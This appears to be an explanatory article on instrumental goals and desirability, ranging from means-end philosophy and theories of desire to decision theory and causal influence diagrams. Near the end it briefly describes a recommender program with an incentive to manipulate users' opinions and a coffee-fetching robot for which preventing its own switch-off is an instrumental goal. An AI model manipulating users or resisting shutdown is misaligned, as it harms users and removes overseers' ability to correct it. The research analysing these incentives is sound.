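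Benjamin Kiesewetter defends the principle that if we ought to do something, we ought to take any necessary means to it. Stephen White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, replies that Kiesewetter's defence against cases of this type relies on assumptions we shouldn't accept without qualification. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) makes the related point that taking a necessary means is pointless unless the person intends to pursue the end.

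The main question is whether the professor should treat his future laziness as a fact to predict or as something for him to decide. Yudkowsky's formula treats it as a fact. If, to use invented numbers, the professor's review is worth 10, the other reviewer's is worth 6, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the professor will write his if he accepts, then accepting is worth 0.2 (2 per cent of 10) and declining is worth 6. A defender of the principle can answer that the professor is able to write the review, and that he shouldn't escape a duty by predicting that he will neglect it.

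Many means make the end more likely without guaranteeing it. Raz sets a threshold by requiring a plan to have a "reasonable" chance of success, but what counts as reasonable seems to depend on what is at stake. An hour's walk along a beach is worth it for a 2 per cent chance of finding a missing child alive, but not for the same chance of finding a lost umbrella.

Niko Kolodny has defended a more general principle without this threshold. On his view, we have some reason to do anything that has a chance of helping to bring about an end we have reason to pursue, and the strength of the reason depends partly on that chance. This principle accounts for the beach example. It also implies that we have a huge number of reasons, because nearly anything has some tiny chance of helping with something. Defenders of the principle can reply that most of these reasons are too weak to mention, so our not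 mentioning them doesn't show that they don't exist.

An end may also not be worth having. Raz argues that a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone just by making her death his goal. His reply to critics, *Instrumental Rationality*, likewise holds that adopting a goal neither is nor provides a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a similar case, in which a madman most wants to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. He ought to press the button if what we ought to do depends only on what we desire, but presumably not if it depends on what is really valuable.

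A murderer who intends to kill his victim, believes that only poison will work, and doesn't intend to use poison is making some kind of mistake. John Broome, in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, explains the mistake as a breach of a conditional requirement. Rationality requires that *if* we intend an end and believe a means is necessary, we intend the means. The murderer can meet this requirement either by intending to use poison or by giving up his intention to kill. So he can be irrational in not intending to use poison even if he has no reason to use it.

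In a contrasting case from Raz, Annabel cares only about her career and doesn't care about feeding her two-year-old child. She still has reason to buy the child food, but buying it is desirable to her only because she wants to stop the child's crying and avoid prosecution.

The examples of the murderer and Annabel show that desirability and reasons pass from ends to means in different ways. The poison inherits desirability from the murderer's goal, although he has no reason to use it. Annabel has a reason to buy food that doesn't depend on what she wants. Means inherit desirability from the ends an agent actually pursues, while the reasons for taking them come from ends worth pursuing. The two rules are similar enough to be easily confused.

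### Dewey's objection

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected the assumption, shared by all these principles, that the value of an end is settled before anyone considers the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retells Charles Lamb's comic story about the invention of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners burn their fingers touching the pigs, lick their fingers and like the taste. From then on, whenever they want roast pork, they build a house, put pigs in it and burn it down.

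Dewey discusses Charles Lamb's story about people who burn down houses to get roast pork. He argues that if ends had value apart from their means, this would not be absurd, since the people got the pork they wanted. It looks absurd only when we judge the end by what it takes to reach it. We therefore judge means by the ends they serve, but also revise our ends when we learn what they require. Dewey thought it a mistake to single out one result as the end and treat everything else as merely a means to it.

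The lost house is also a consequence, which fully answers the pork story. If roast pork is worth 5 and a house is worth 1,000, burning down the house for the pork is worth −995. The pork is still worth 5, and the action's value still comes from the values of its outcomes. The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's example of the weedkiller that ruins a neighbour's well.

Simple addition doesn't cover every case, though. A mountaineer may want very much to stand on a summit but have no desire to be flown there by helicopter. Arriving by helicopter would make the summit itself worth less to her, even if the flight were free. A theorist can handle this by giving values to whole courses of events, such as "climbing to the summit", instead of to the summit on its own. This concedes more to Dewey, since the end no longer has a value apart from the means, but the values can still be fixed in advance.

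The reply leaves out how people come to have those values. Suppose a student wants to be a concert pianist, learns that it takes eight hours of practice a day, and gives up. She may still want the career as much as before but find the practice too demanding. Or she may have spent a year on scales and discovered that she doesn't much want to be a pianist. We could find out which by asking whether she would take the career if it required no practice. If she wouldn't, the end itself has lost its value for her, and weighing the burden of practice against it doesn't explain that change.

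A defender of fixed ends can say that the student always wanted a satisfying life and has learned that playing concerts wouldn't give her one. The career was only a subgoal, and she has revised only her belief about it. That is no doubt true of some students. But if a theorist explains every change of mind this way, no change of mind could count against the theory. And "a satisfying life" is so vague that the student may have to decide what it includes before she can use it to judge the value of anything else.

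Dewey also thought that wanting a thing for its own sake could make it more useful. In *Educational Values*, a 1916 chapter reprinted on the site Owl Eyes, he argues that pupils should at some time enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, just as they should enjoy poetry. He thinks a pupil who never does will miss some of arithmetic's usefulness for other purposes.

### What people desire and what is worth desiring

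"Desirable" can mean that people desire a thing or that they ought to. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill relied on a connection between the two to argue that happiness is desirable as an end. He argued that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Likewise, the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people do desire it. He concluded that since everyone desires their own happiness, happiness is desirable.

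In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected that "desirable" isn't analogous to "visible". "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable", in the sense Mill needs, means worth desiring, as "detestable" means deserving to be detested. People also desire bad things, so a smoker's craving shows that cigarettes can be desired, but not that they are worth desiring.

Mill's defenders point out that he offered desire as evidence of desirability, not as a definition of it. A fever is evidence of an infection, but it isn't the infection. If people of all kinds who have tried both health and sickness want to be healthy, that is at least some evidence that health is worth having. This reading answers the charge that Mill confused two meanings of "desirable", but it leaves him with a much weaker argument. The smoker's craving is evidence too, and we need something other than desire to decide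 when to discount it.

Moore thought that for any proposed definition of "good", such as "what people desire", we can still sensibly ask whether what people desire is good. He took this to show that goodness is a simple property that can't be defined in other terms. Stephen Darwall (2003) notes in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value* that Moore didn't claim to be the first to hold that ethics has a core that can't be reduced to anything else. But Moore's test can show only that two expressions differ in meaning, not that they pick out different things. Someone in 1700 who had the words could sensibly have asked whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it is.

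In another paper, *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard contrasts two kinds of theory about good ends. Subjectivism identifies good ends by some psychological state, such as pleasure or desire. Objectivism, represented by Moore, treats goodness as a property that an end has whether or not anyone cares about it. She looks for a position between them in Immanuel Kant. On her reading, many good things are good because people choose them, and those people have a value that doesn't depend on being chosen.

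Langton disagrees with this account of where people get their value, and cites Maria von Herbert, a young woman who had studied Kant's work and wrote to him in 1791. After losing someone she loved, Maria reported that nothing attracted her and that she felt superfluous. She had stopped valuing both herself and other things. If things were desirable only because people desired them, very little would have been desirable for Maria. Most of us would rather believe that she had lost sight of things worth wanting, and that she mattered whether or not she thought so.

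The *desirability* that Yudkowsky asks about is a matter of fact, not value, since a murderer's goal system has it as much as anyone's. (Richard Jeffrey's technical sense of the word, discussed in "What the axioms of decision theory say desirability is", also implies nothing about what is worth wanting.) Moore's criticism would apply to an argument that a state was worth bringing about because some agent ranked it highly, but it doesn't apply to a theory of desirability in this factual sense.

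### What state a desire is

If desirability is a fact about an agent, we should be able to say which fact. Philosophers come closest to this in their rival theories of desire. People who desire something tend to act, to feel pleasure or disappointment, and to learn from what happens. *Desire* (Schroeder, 2006) describes how theorists who want their accounts to fit the natural sciences disagree about which of these is the nature of desire and which are only its usual effects.

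In the simplest form of the most widely held theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to do what brings it about. This implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter, so the theory's defenders revise it: to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about. The revised theory fits Yudkowsky's distinction between a mind and a thermostat.

Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample to the view that wanting something is being disposed to do what you believe will bring it about. A nervous tennis player believes that if she serves in a certain way she will double-fault, and this belief makes her serve that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will bring about a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Some philosophers reply that a desire has the function of producing action, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, whereas a belief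 about double faults doesn't have the function of causing them. The reply works, but it makes whether a state is a desire depend on how the state arose or what it is for, which an observer can't tell from the player's movements.

People also seem to want things that no action could bring about. Someone may wish that she had never been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of anything she does. Defenders of the action theory can call these wishes rather than desires. Leaving them out matters little for a theory of choice, since an agent doesn't need to rank what it can't affect.

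According to the pleasure theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson defends the theory by imagining creatures that can feel but have no disposition to act. If such a creature would be delighted by sunshine and miserable in rain, it seems to want sunshine, but the action theory implies that it does not.

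The main objection to the pleasure theory is that it reverses cause and effect. We are usually pleased because we got what we wanted, which suggests that the wanting came first. Hume argued for this order in his second appendix. Someone without vanity doesn't enjoy praise, and someone without ambition doesn't enjoy power. Hunger makes us seek food directly, and we can then also desire the pleasure of satisfying it.

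Hume argued against the claim that people only ever want pleasure, which the pleasure theory doesn't make. A vain man may want praise itself, and his wanting it may consist in being disposed to enjoy it. But then his desire can't explain his enjoyment, just as a pill's tendency to make people sleep can't explain why it makes them sleep. Carolyn Morillo avoids this problem by identifying pleasure with an event in the brain that also helps to cause action, so whether she is right depends on evidence about brains.

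A third group of theories connects desire with goodness. In the simplest version, wanting something is believing that it is good. Maria von Herbert seems to be a counterexample, since she could presumably have agreed that friendship and science were good without being drawn to them. David Lewis added a formal objection to the thesis that a rational person is motivated to bring something about to the degree that she believes it good. He showed that the thesis leads to inconsistencies within a standard form of decision theory, because new evidence changes beliefs and desires by different rules. Several philosophers have replied with other versions of the thesis.

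Stampe and Graham Oddie identify desire with an *appearance* of goodness instead. A stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a cigarette can seem good to someone who believes it is bad for her, and a friendship can fail to seem good to someone who believes it is. This view accounts for Maria's case and avoids Lewis's argument.

Rats are a harder case for these theories. A rat wants to get away from a cat, but it is doubtful that anything appears *good* to a rat. A defender could answer that a hungry rat's attraction to food is a primitive appearance of goodness. The defender would then have to explain what makes it an appearance of goodness and not simply a tendency to eat. Answering that the rat wants the food would be circular, because these theories explain wanting in terms of appearances of goodness.

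Schroeder proposed a theory of desire based on learning in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Animals and people have a mechanism that strengthens or weakens their tendencies according to whether things turn out better or worse than expected. On Schroeder's theory, wanting something for its own sake consists in this mechanism treating it as a reward. He considers action and pleasure normal effects of desire but not part of what it is.

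Schroeder's theory allows that an organism could want sunny days without feeling good about them, feeling bad about clouds, or being inclined to do anything to bring them about, as long as its representations of sunny days drove the right sort of learning. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, because people ordinarily think of desire in terms of acting and feeling. Defenders of the theory can reply that ordinary ideas don't settle what a natural thing is. Atomic structure is what makes something gold, even though people recognized gold by its colour and weight long before chemists discovered that structure.

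The theories also give different accounts of how much someone wants a thing, which matters because desirability has to be a quantity. Depending on the theory, the strength of a desire could be the strength of the disposition to act, the amount of pleasure, how good the thing seems, or how much learning the desire drives. The encyclopedia's article on desire raises a difficulty using the example of a parent who wants a child, Cecilia, to do well. The parent is less disposed to act when sleepy or in low spirits, and feels worse about Cecilia being bitten by a dog than about her catching chicken pox, even if the two would do about the same harm. But the parent doesn't seem to want Cecilia to do well any less when sleepy. A theory that identifies the desire with one of its visible effects has to explain why the desire stays steady while the effect varies.

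The learning theory can treat those changes as changes in the effects of desire. *Holistic* theories can too. They say that a creature wants something if it has enough of the usual features of wanting it, and that no single feature is essential. Some holists look for an internal state that plays most of the roles of a desire. Others count a creature as wanting something if that is the best interpretation of its behaviour as a whole. "What behaviour alone can tell about a goal system" discusses this approach in connection with Daniel Dennett.

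The theories disagree about particular cases. A chess program such as Deep Blue picks the moves it calculates are most likely to win. According to the action theory, it wants to win if its calculations count as beliefs. According to the pleasure theory, it wants to win only if it feels something, and according to Schroeder's theory, it doesn't want to win if winning never changes how it plays. The theorists would still disagree even if they knew every fact about the games.

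### Where argument runs out

Philosophical argument can show that a definition is circular. According to *Pleasure and Desire*, most philosophers define a pleasant experience as one that a person wants to have or to continue. Anyone who accepts this can't also define wanting as a disposition to feel pleasure. Yudkowsky's early glossary explains goals and desirability in a similarly circular way. To avoid the problem, a theorist has to explain at least one of the terms without using the others, as Morillo and Schroeder do by appealing to the brain. Argument can also expose an unjustified step from fact to norm, such as concluding that an end is good because an agent has been pursuing it consistently.

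We can't find out which mechanism a particular agent has by arguing about definitions. Two people may catch the same train every morning, one because she works out each day that it will get her to her job, the other from a habit that would take her to the station even on a public holiday. Analyzing the word "desire" can help us decide what to call each of them, but we can't use it to find out which is which. Morillo and Schroeder agree that the brain's dopamine system is a common cause of action and pleasure, but disagree about whether its activity *is* pleasure or only one of the causes of pleasure. That dispute has to be settled by experiment rather than analysis (see "Experiments on animals and people").

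## What the axioms of decision theory say desirability is

Decision theorists assume that an agent ranks some things above others, lay down rules that its ranking should obey, and prove what follows, all without first defining desire. *The Logic of Decision* (1965), by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, presents a theory of this kind in which "desirability" is a technical term. It assigns desirabilities to *propositions*, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "the article is under the word limit". One can think of a proposition as the set of all possible worlds in which it is true.

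In Jeffrey's theory, an action is a proposition too. "I cut the last paragraph" differs from other propositions only in that the writer can make it true. An agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true, so rain is more desirable than drought if the agent would rather learn that it will rain than that there will be a drought.

### An average over the ways a thing could happen

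If X and Y can't both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is an average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

des(X or Y) = [P(X) des(X) + P(Y) des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose a writer wants his article to be under the word limit. This could happen in two ways. He could trim needless words, with probability 0.3 and desirability 8, or his editor could cut the ending, with probability 0.1 and desirability 4. The desirability of being under the limit is then (0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.4 = 7. This is closer to 8 than to 4 because trimming is three times as likely as the editor's cut.

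Now the writer hears that the editor is in a hurry, so the probability of a chopped ending rises to 0.3 and the subgoal's desirability falls to (0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 4) / 0.6 = 6. The writer likes trimming and chopping as much as before, but learning that the subgoal had been achieved would now be worse news. The rule also covers Yudkowsky's steam shovel example. Using a steam shovel is a terrible way to get into a car, but it is so unlikely that it hardly affects the average.

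Jeffrey's rule has no separate term for intrinsic utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts it with the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, who distinguished the utility of final outcomes from the expected utility of acts. One of Savage's outcomes was a refreshing swim with friends. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) points out that a swimmer may get cramp and may then drown, so how much anyone wants the swim depends on how likely they think each is. In the mathematician Ethan Bolker's version of Jeffrey's theory, every proposition can be split into more specific ones without end, so no proposition has a desirability that is independent of the agent's beliefs.

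This makes it hard to identify an agent's final goals from its desirabilities alone. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* gives the standard example, in which each possible world has a utility and the desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the worlds where it is true. Good writing is then desirable if the worlds that contain it are better on average. A writer who loves good prose and a writer who only wants the fee could both assign good writing a desirability of 10.

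### From preferences to numbers

Jeffrey's rule takes probabilities and desirabilities as given. A *representation theorem* shows when an agent's preferences alone are enough to supply such numbers.

The simplest theorems use lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order describe this ranking. To find how far apart the holidays are in desirability, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If this happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok is then 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

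This works only if her preferences satisfy certain axioms. Under *transitivity*, if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. Someone who would swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A could repeat the cycle and lose money each time. Under *completeness*, she can compare any two options. This axiom is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it isn't obvious that a reasonable person must have a view.

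Bolker proved a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory in 1966. The theorem needs no lotteries, so the agent doesn't have to imagine something like a coin toss that controls the weather. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, which roughly means free of sudden jumps. They must also obey *averaging*, which means that "X or Y" ranks between X and Y, or level with both if X and Y are level.

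The last axiom, *impartiality*, lets us derive probabilities from preferences. Suppose A and B are equally good news, C is better news than either, and no two of them can be true together. If A is less probable than B, "A or C" is better news than "B or C", because C makes up a larger share of its probability. If "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good news, A and B must be equally probable. The axiom requires this test to have the same result whichever C we use. Jeffrey defended the axiom by writing that it was "there because we need it".

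If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms and the set of propositions is rich enough, then by Bolker's theorem there are a probability function and a desirability function such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher desirability. Usually more than one such pair of functions fits the same preferences, and the pairs can differ greatly.

For example, suppose Ann thinks sun and rain are equally likely tomorrow. On a scale where learning nothing has desirability 0, sun has a desirability of 1 for her and rain −1. Ben thinks sun is three times as likely as rain, and for him sun has a desirability of 2/3 and rain −2. We can get all of Ben's numbers from Ann's by multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + des/2, where des is its desirability for Ann, and dividing its desirability by the same amount. As long as all of Ann's desirabilities are above −2, this leaves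 every proposition in the same order, so Ann and Ben have exactly the same preferences even though they assign different probabilities to sun and rain.

Ann and Ben would still agree in their rankings after learning that E is true, because they would then rank A by the desirability of "A and E", which they already agreed about. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, explain that their disagreement about probability is unavoidable, because two different probability functions on a set of propositions as rich as Bolker's must put some pair of propositions in a different order. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions ways to remove the ambiguity, such as assuming that utility is unbounded or adding judgements of probability as a separate starting point. If desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, any conversion like the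 one from Ann to Ben would give some proposition a negative probability.

### Whether the number explains anything

Suppose a man picks tea over coffee, and a theorist gives tea a utility of 2 and coffee a utility of 1. If the numbers only record that he picks tea, saying he picked it because its utility was higher explains nothing. Utilities worked out from his past choices can still predict his next one, just as a tide table predicts high water without causing it.

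*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defines *behaviourism* as the view that preferences and beliefs in social-scientific theories merely redescribe behaviour. *Mentalism* is the view that they are real phenomena that we can't observe directly, like electrons. Dietrich and List defend mentalism. On their view, choices are evidence of desirability, as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature, and desirability can explain those choices.

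For a behaviourist, Ann and Ben don't disagree about anything if their preferences match, and both sets of numbers describe both people. A mentalist can hold that Ann still thinks rain more likely than Ben does, and that we would have to study how they think to find out. The views also differ over completeness. If preferring is just choosing, a person's preferences are automatically complete, because a person who has to choose will choose something. If preferring is a judgement, her preferences may be incomplete, because she may not have judged how some options compare.

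*On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2016) argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing how people choose, but that we can't do without the behaviourist reading for telling them how they ought to choose.

Attitudes to risk show why it matters whether utility summarizes preferences or measures the strength of desires. Suppose a woman wants £2 million exactly twice as much as £1 million, but would rather have £1 million for certain than a 55 per cent chance of £2 million. Her preferences can still obey the axioms. If the utility of no money is set at 0, the theorist will give £2 million a utility less than 1.82 times that of £1 million. That number combines how much she wants the money with how much she dislikes risk, so it doesn't measure the strength of her desire. If utility is only a summary, advising her to maximize expected utility amounts to telling her to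 keep her preferences consistent. But the theorem gives her no reason to maximize the average strength of satisfied desire, so if that is what utility means, she may reasonably prefer to play safe.

Philosophers still disagree about which reading is right. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should treat the preferences in these models as behavioural. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that recent philosophical defences of the behavioural approach all fail.

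A number derived from an agent's preferences can explain them only if something in the agent corresponds to the number and helps produce the preferences. The theorem can't establish this, because it holds no matter where the preferences come from. A person, a committee and a computer program could all satisfy the axioms. The theorem does show that everything an agent cares about fits on one scale if the agent's preferences obey the axioms, though that scale may exist only in the theorist's description.

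### Which links carry desirability

Suppose a gene (C) makes people enjoy morning walks and also protects their hearts, while the walks do nothing for the heart. A woman who doesn't know whether she has the gene values a long life (B) at 100. The probability of a long life given that she goes for a walk (A), P(B|A), is 0.8, and the probability given that she doesn't, P(B|not A), is 0.2.

*Evidential decision theory* uses these conditional probabilities, as Jeffrey's averaging rule does. Walking is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 and not walking is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, so walking has an advantage of 60. In *causal decision theory*, only the effects of walking matter. The woman already has the gene or lacks it, so her chance of a long life is the same whether or not she walks. If that chance is 50 per cent, both options are worth 50 and walking has no advantage. Yudkowsky's rule gives the same answer,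 because it requires a subgoal to cause its goal.

Defenders of the evidential theory can reply that the woman presumably knows whether she enjoys walking. If the gene affects her walking only through that enjoyment, she already has all the evidence about the gene that going out could give her. Her conditional probabilities are then equal, and the advantage of 60 disappears. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept that this type of defence works in some cases, but argue that the evidential theory fails in others where the defence doesn't help.

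Broome thinks the causal objection may defeat Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision but doesn't undermine it as a theory of value. The woman would be right to be pleased to learn that she is going for a walk, since this suggests that she has the gene, but wrong to go for that reason. So desirability in Jeffrey's sense is how welcome something is as news. When an action is a sign of something it doesn't cause, this differs from the quantity by which an agent should rank its actions.

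For a long time, the evidential theory had one clear advantage over the causal theory, the support of Bolker's theorem. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) calls the lack of an adequate theorem the main weakness in the foundations of the causal theory and sets out to supply one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a third rule, *functional decision theory*. It counts both what the agent's action causes and what depends logically on the outcome of the agent's reasoning. In their main example, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know they reason the same way.

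Under the causal theory, the agent should defect, because her choice can't affect her twin's and she gets $1,000 more by defecting whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000. An agent who follows the functional rule treats her choice as the answer to a calculation that both of them are doing, just as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. If the answer is "cooperate", both cooperate. Her cooperation therefore inherits desirability from her twin's, although neither causes the other. Under this rule, the morning walk inherits no desirability from a long life, because the gene isn't calculating what the woman will decide.

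| Relation between an action and a good result | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The action causes the result | inherits | inherits | inherits |
| A common cause, such as a gene, produces both | inherits | doesn't | doesn't |
| The result depends on a copy of the agent's reasoning | inherits | doesn't | inherits |

The functional rule requires the agent to suppose something impossible. The output of a fixed procedure with fixed inputs is logically necessary, just as 6,288 + 1,048 must equal 7,336. Yet an agent whose procedure will yield "cooperate" must work out what would happen if it yielded "defect". Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with the causal one. They answer that people manage it in practice. Mathematicians, for example,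 reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true.

That answer suggests that such reasoning is possible, but it doesn't give a rule for it. A perfect twin is the easiest case. If the other player is a stranger who reasons only somewhat like the agent, someone has to decide how much of the stranger's reasoning to change along with the agent's. Until then, it isn't clear how much desirability the agent's cooperation inherits.

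### Instrumental goals in a causal diagram

In a *causal influence diagram*, squares stand for decisions, circles for events and diamonds for utility. Arrows lead from causes to effects, or into a decision from whatever the agent knows when it decides. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used such diagrams to define an instrumental goal, or "instrumental control incentive". An agent has this incentive on a variable X if its decision affects expected utility through X, setting aside the decision's other effects.

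One of their examples is a program that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best policy is to show provocative posts, which make the user angry and get 10 clicks. Now imagine showing the same posts to the same user, but with the opinions he would have had after milder posts. If he would click only 6 times, the other 4 clicks come from the change in his opinions, so the program has an incentive to cause that change. If he would still click 10 times, his anger is a side effect.

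Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to utility. Without a path, there is no incentive whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that some numbers would create one, and the actual numbers may not. The designers could remove the path through opinions by rewarding the program for *predicted* clicks, using a separate model of what the user originally liked. The program would still try to find posts he would enjoy, but changing his opinions would not increase its reward.

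The diagram shows which things could inherit desirability, but not how much. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strengths of different incentives, and that using them requires already knowing the causal relations. The method also assumes the causal answer to the question about the gene. No arrow runs from the morning walk to a long life, so the woman has no incentive to walk as a means to a long life.

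*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of diagram to define what an agent *intends*. In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

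The definition has to cover people who act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and no single benefit would have been enough to make her give. If she were guaranteed one of them whether or not she gave, giving might still be better than keeping the money. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make keeping the money just as good as giving. That set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

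Intention in this sense depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose Louis is driving nervously to his uncle's house, planning to kill him, when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill him in that way, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else. Ward and colleagues also give a definition that uses only changes in behaviour, and prove that it agrees with the first under certain assumptions about how well the agent adapts (discussed in "What behaviour alone can tell about a goal system").

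Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same path as an instrumental control incentive, from the decision through the outcome to utility. In their example of a robot that fetches coffee, the coffee, getting the beans, running the espresso machine and preventing anyone from switching the robot off all lie on such a path. The test identifies everything the robot pursues, but doesn't separate the final goal from the subgoals. Separating them requires looking at which events have an arrow directly into utility, and whoever drew the diagram put those arrows there.

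### Whether desirability could be a belief

If desirability were just the degree to which an agent believed a thing to be good, it would not need to be specified separately from the agent's beliefs. David Lewis sides with Hume in *Desire as belief* (1988) and gives a formal objection to that thesis.

Lewis expressed the opposing view as an equation. In the wording of *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, every proposition A has a counterpart, "A halo", whose probability always equals the expected value of A. We can read "A halo" as "it would be good if A were true". Lewis also assumed *invariance*, which means that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This seems to follow from Jeffrey's rule, because the desirability of A is an average over the ways A could be true, and learning A rules out none of them.

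Together these create a problem. Before someone learns A, its desirability is the probability that A would be good. Afterwards, it is the probability that A would be good *given that A is true*. Invariance requires these two probabilities to be equal, whatever else the person has learned.

But they can't always be equal. Suppose a woman is wondering whether a friend will come to dinner and whether it would be good if he came. She considers the four combinations equally likely, so the probability that it would be good is 1/2, both overall and given that he comes. Then she learns something that rules out only the case in which he stays away and it wouldn't have been good. It would be good in two of the three equally likely cases that remain, so the overall probability that it would be good is now 2/3, but given that he comes, it is still 1/2. The equation now gives the visit a desirability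 of 2/3, which would have to drop to 1/2 as soon as she learned that he was coming, and that contradicts invariance.

In *Desire Expectation Invariance*, Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson argue that invariance is implausible and inconsistent with the standard formulation of the decision theory that Lewis used. For example, on a scale where no news counts as 0, sun has a desirability of 1 for Ann while she is unsure of it, but 0 once she is certain of it, because it is no longer news. A defender of Lewis could instead use a scale fixed by the utilities of possible worlds, on which sun stays at 1. So the argument partly depends on whether desirability measures how good a thing is or how much better it is than what the agent already expects.

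Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, still connects desire to goodness but changes the equation. He argues that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its *expected goodness*, the average of how good it might turn out to be if it happened. In the dinner example, with a good visit worth 1 and any other visit worth 0, this gives 1/2 both before and after she learns that her friend is coming. Broome thinks this view is consistent with decision theory and that Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept it.

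Lewis's equation covers every proposition, so it applies to subgoals as well as final goals. Suppose a patient cares only about recovering, which is worth 1. Under the evidential rule, the desirability of taking a pill is the probability of recovery given that she takes it. Her confidence in a single proposition, such as "the pill leads to recovery", might equal this probability at first, but new evidence can make the two differ. Suppose she learns only that she will take the pill or the proposition is true, or both. This rules out no case in which she takes the pill, so the pill's desirability stays the same. But it normally makes the proposition more probable, so the two numbers are no longer equal.

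This is only a small problem for subgoals. The patient's conditional probability is still part of what she believes, and once the value of recovery is fixed, her beliefs determine how desirable the pill is. So a subgoal can still be just a belief about what leads to what, as Yudkowsky claims, as long as that belief can be a conditional probability. Under a causal rule, the pill's desirability could be her confidence that it *would* bring about recovery. That confidence might change when she learned that she was going to take the pill, so invariance would fail. Williams argues in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010) that adopting a causal rule doesn't easily rescue the general thesis, because versions of Lewis's argument also work against some formulations of causal decision theory.

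The patient doesn't want recovery itself as a means to anything, so the only belief that could make it desirable is one about its value, such as that recovery is good. Followers of Hume and their opponents disagree about whether such a belief does make it desirable. If Lewis is right, its desirability can't be her degree of confidence that it is good, but it could still be the amount of good she expects from it, as Broome proposes. The axioms would hold equally well, though, if she wanted to recover and had no opinion about whether recovery was good.

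## Theorems on passing value to subgoals

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, has a method for working out what a distant end is worth many steps earlier, and several theorems about that method. The axioms of decision theory limit how an agent may rank things but don't provide such a method. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number at each step, its *reward*, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on under a given policy. Reward corresponds to Yudkowsky's intrinsic utility, and value to desirability.

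### Value in a corridor

In a simple example, an agent can step left or right in a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and G. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the *discount factor*, γ, which is 0.9 here.

From C, the agent can get the reward of 1 with its next step, so C has a value of 1. B is one step further back, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and A's is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. B and C give no reward themselves. If a wall blocked the way from C to G, the values of all three squares would drop to 0.

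The mathematician Richard Bellman gave the general rule in the 1950s:

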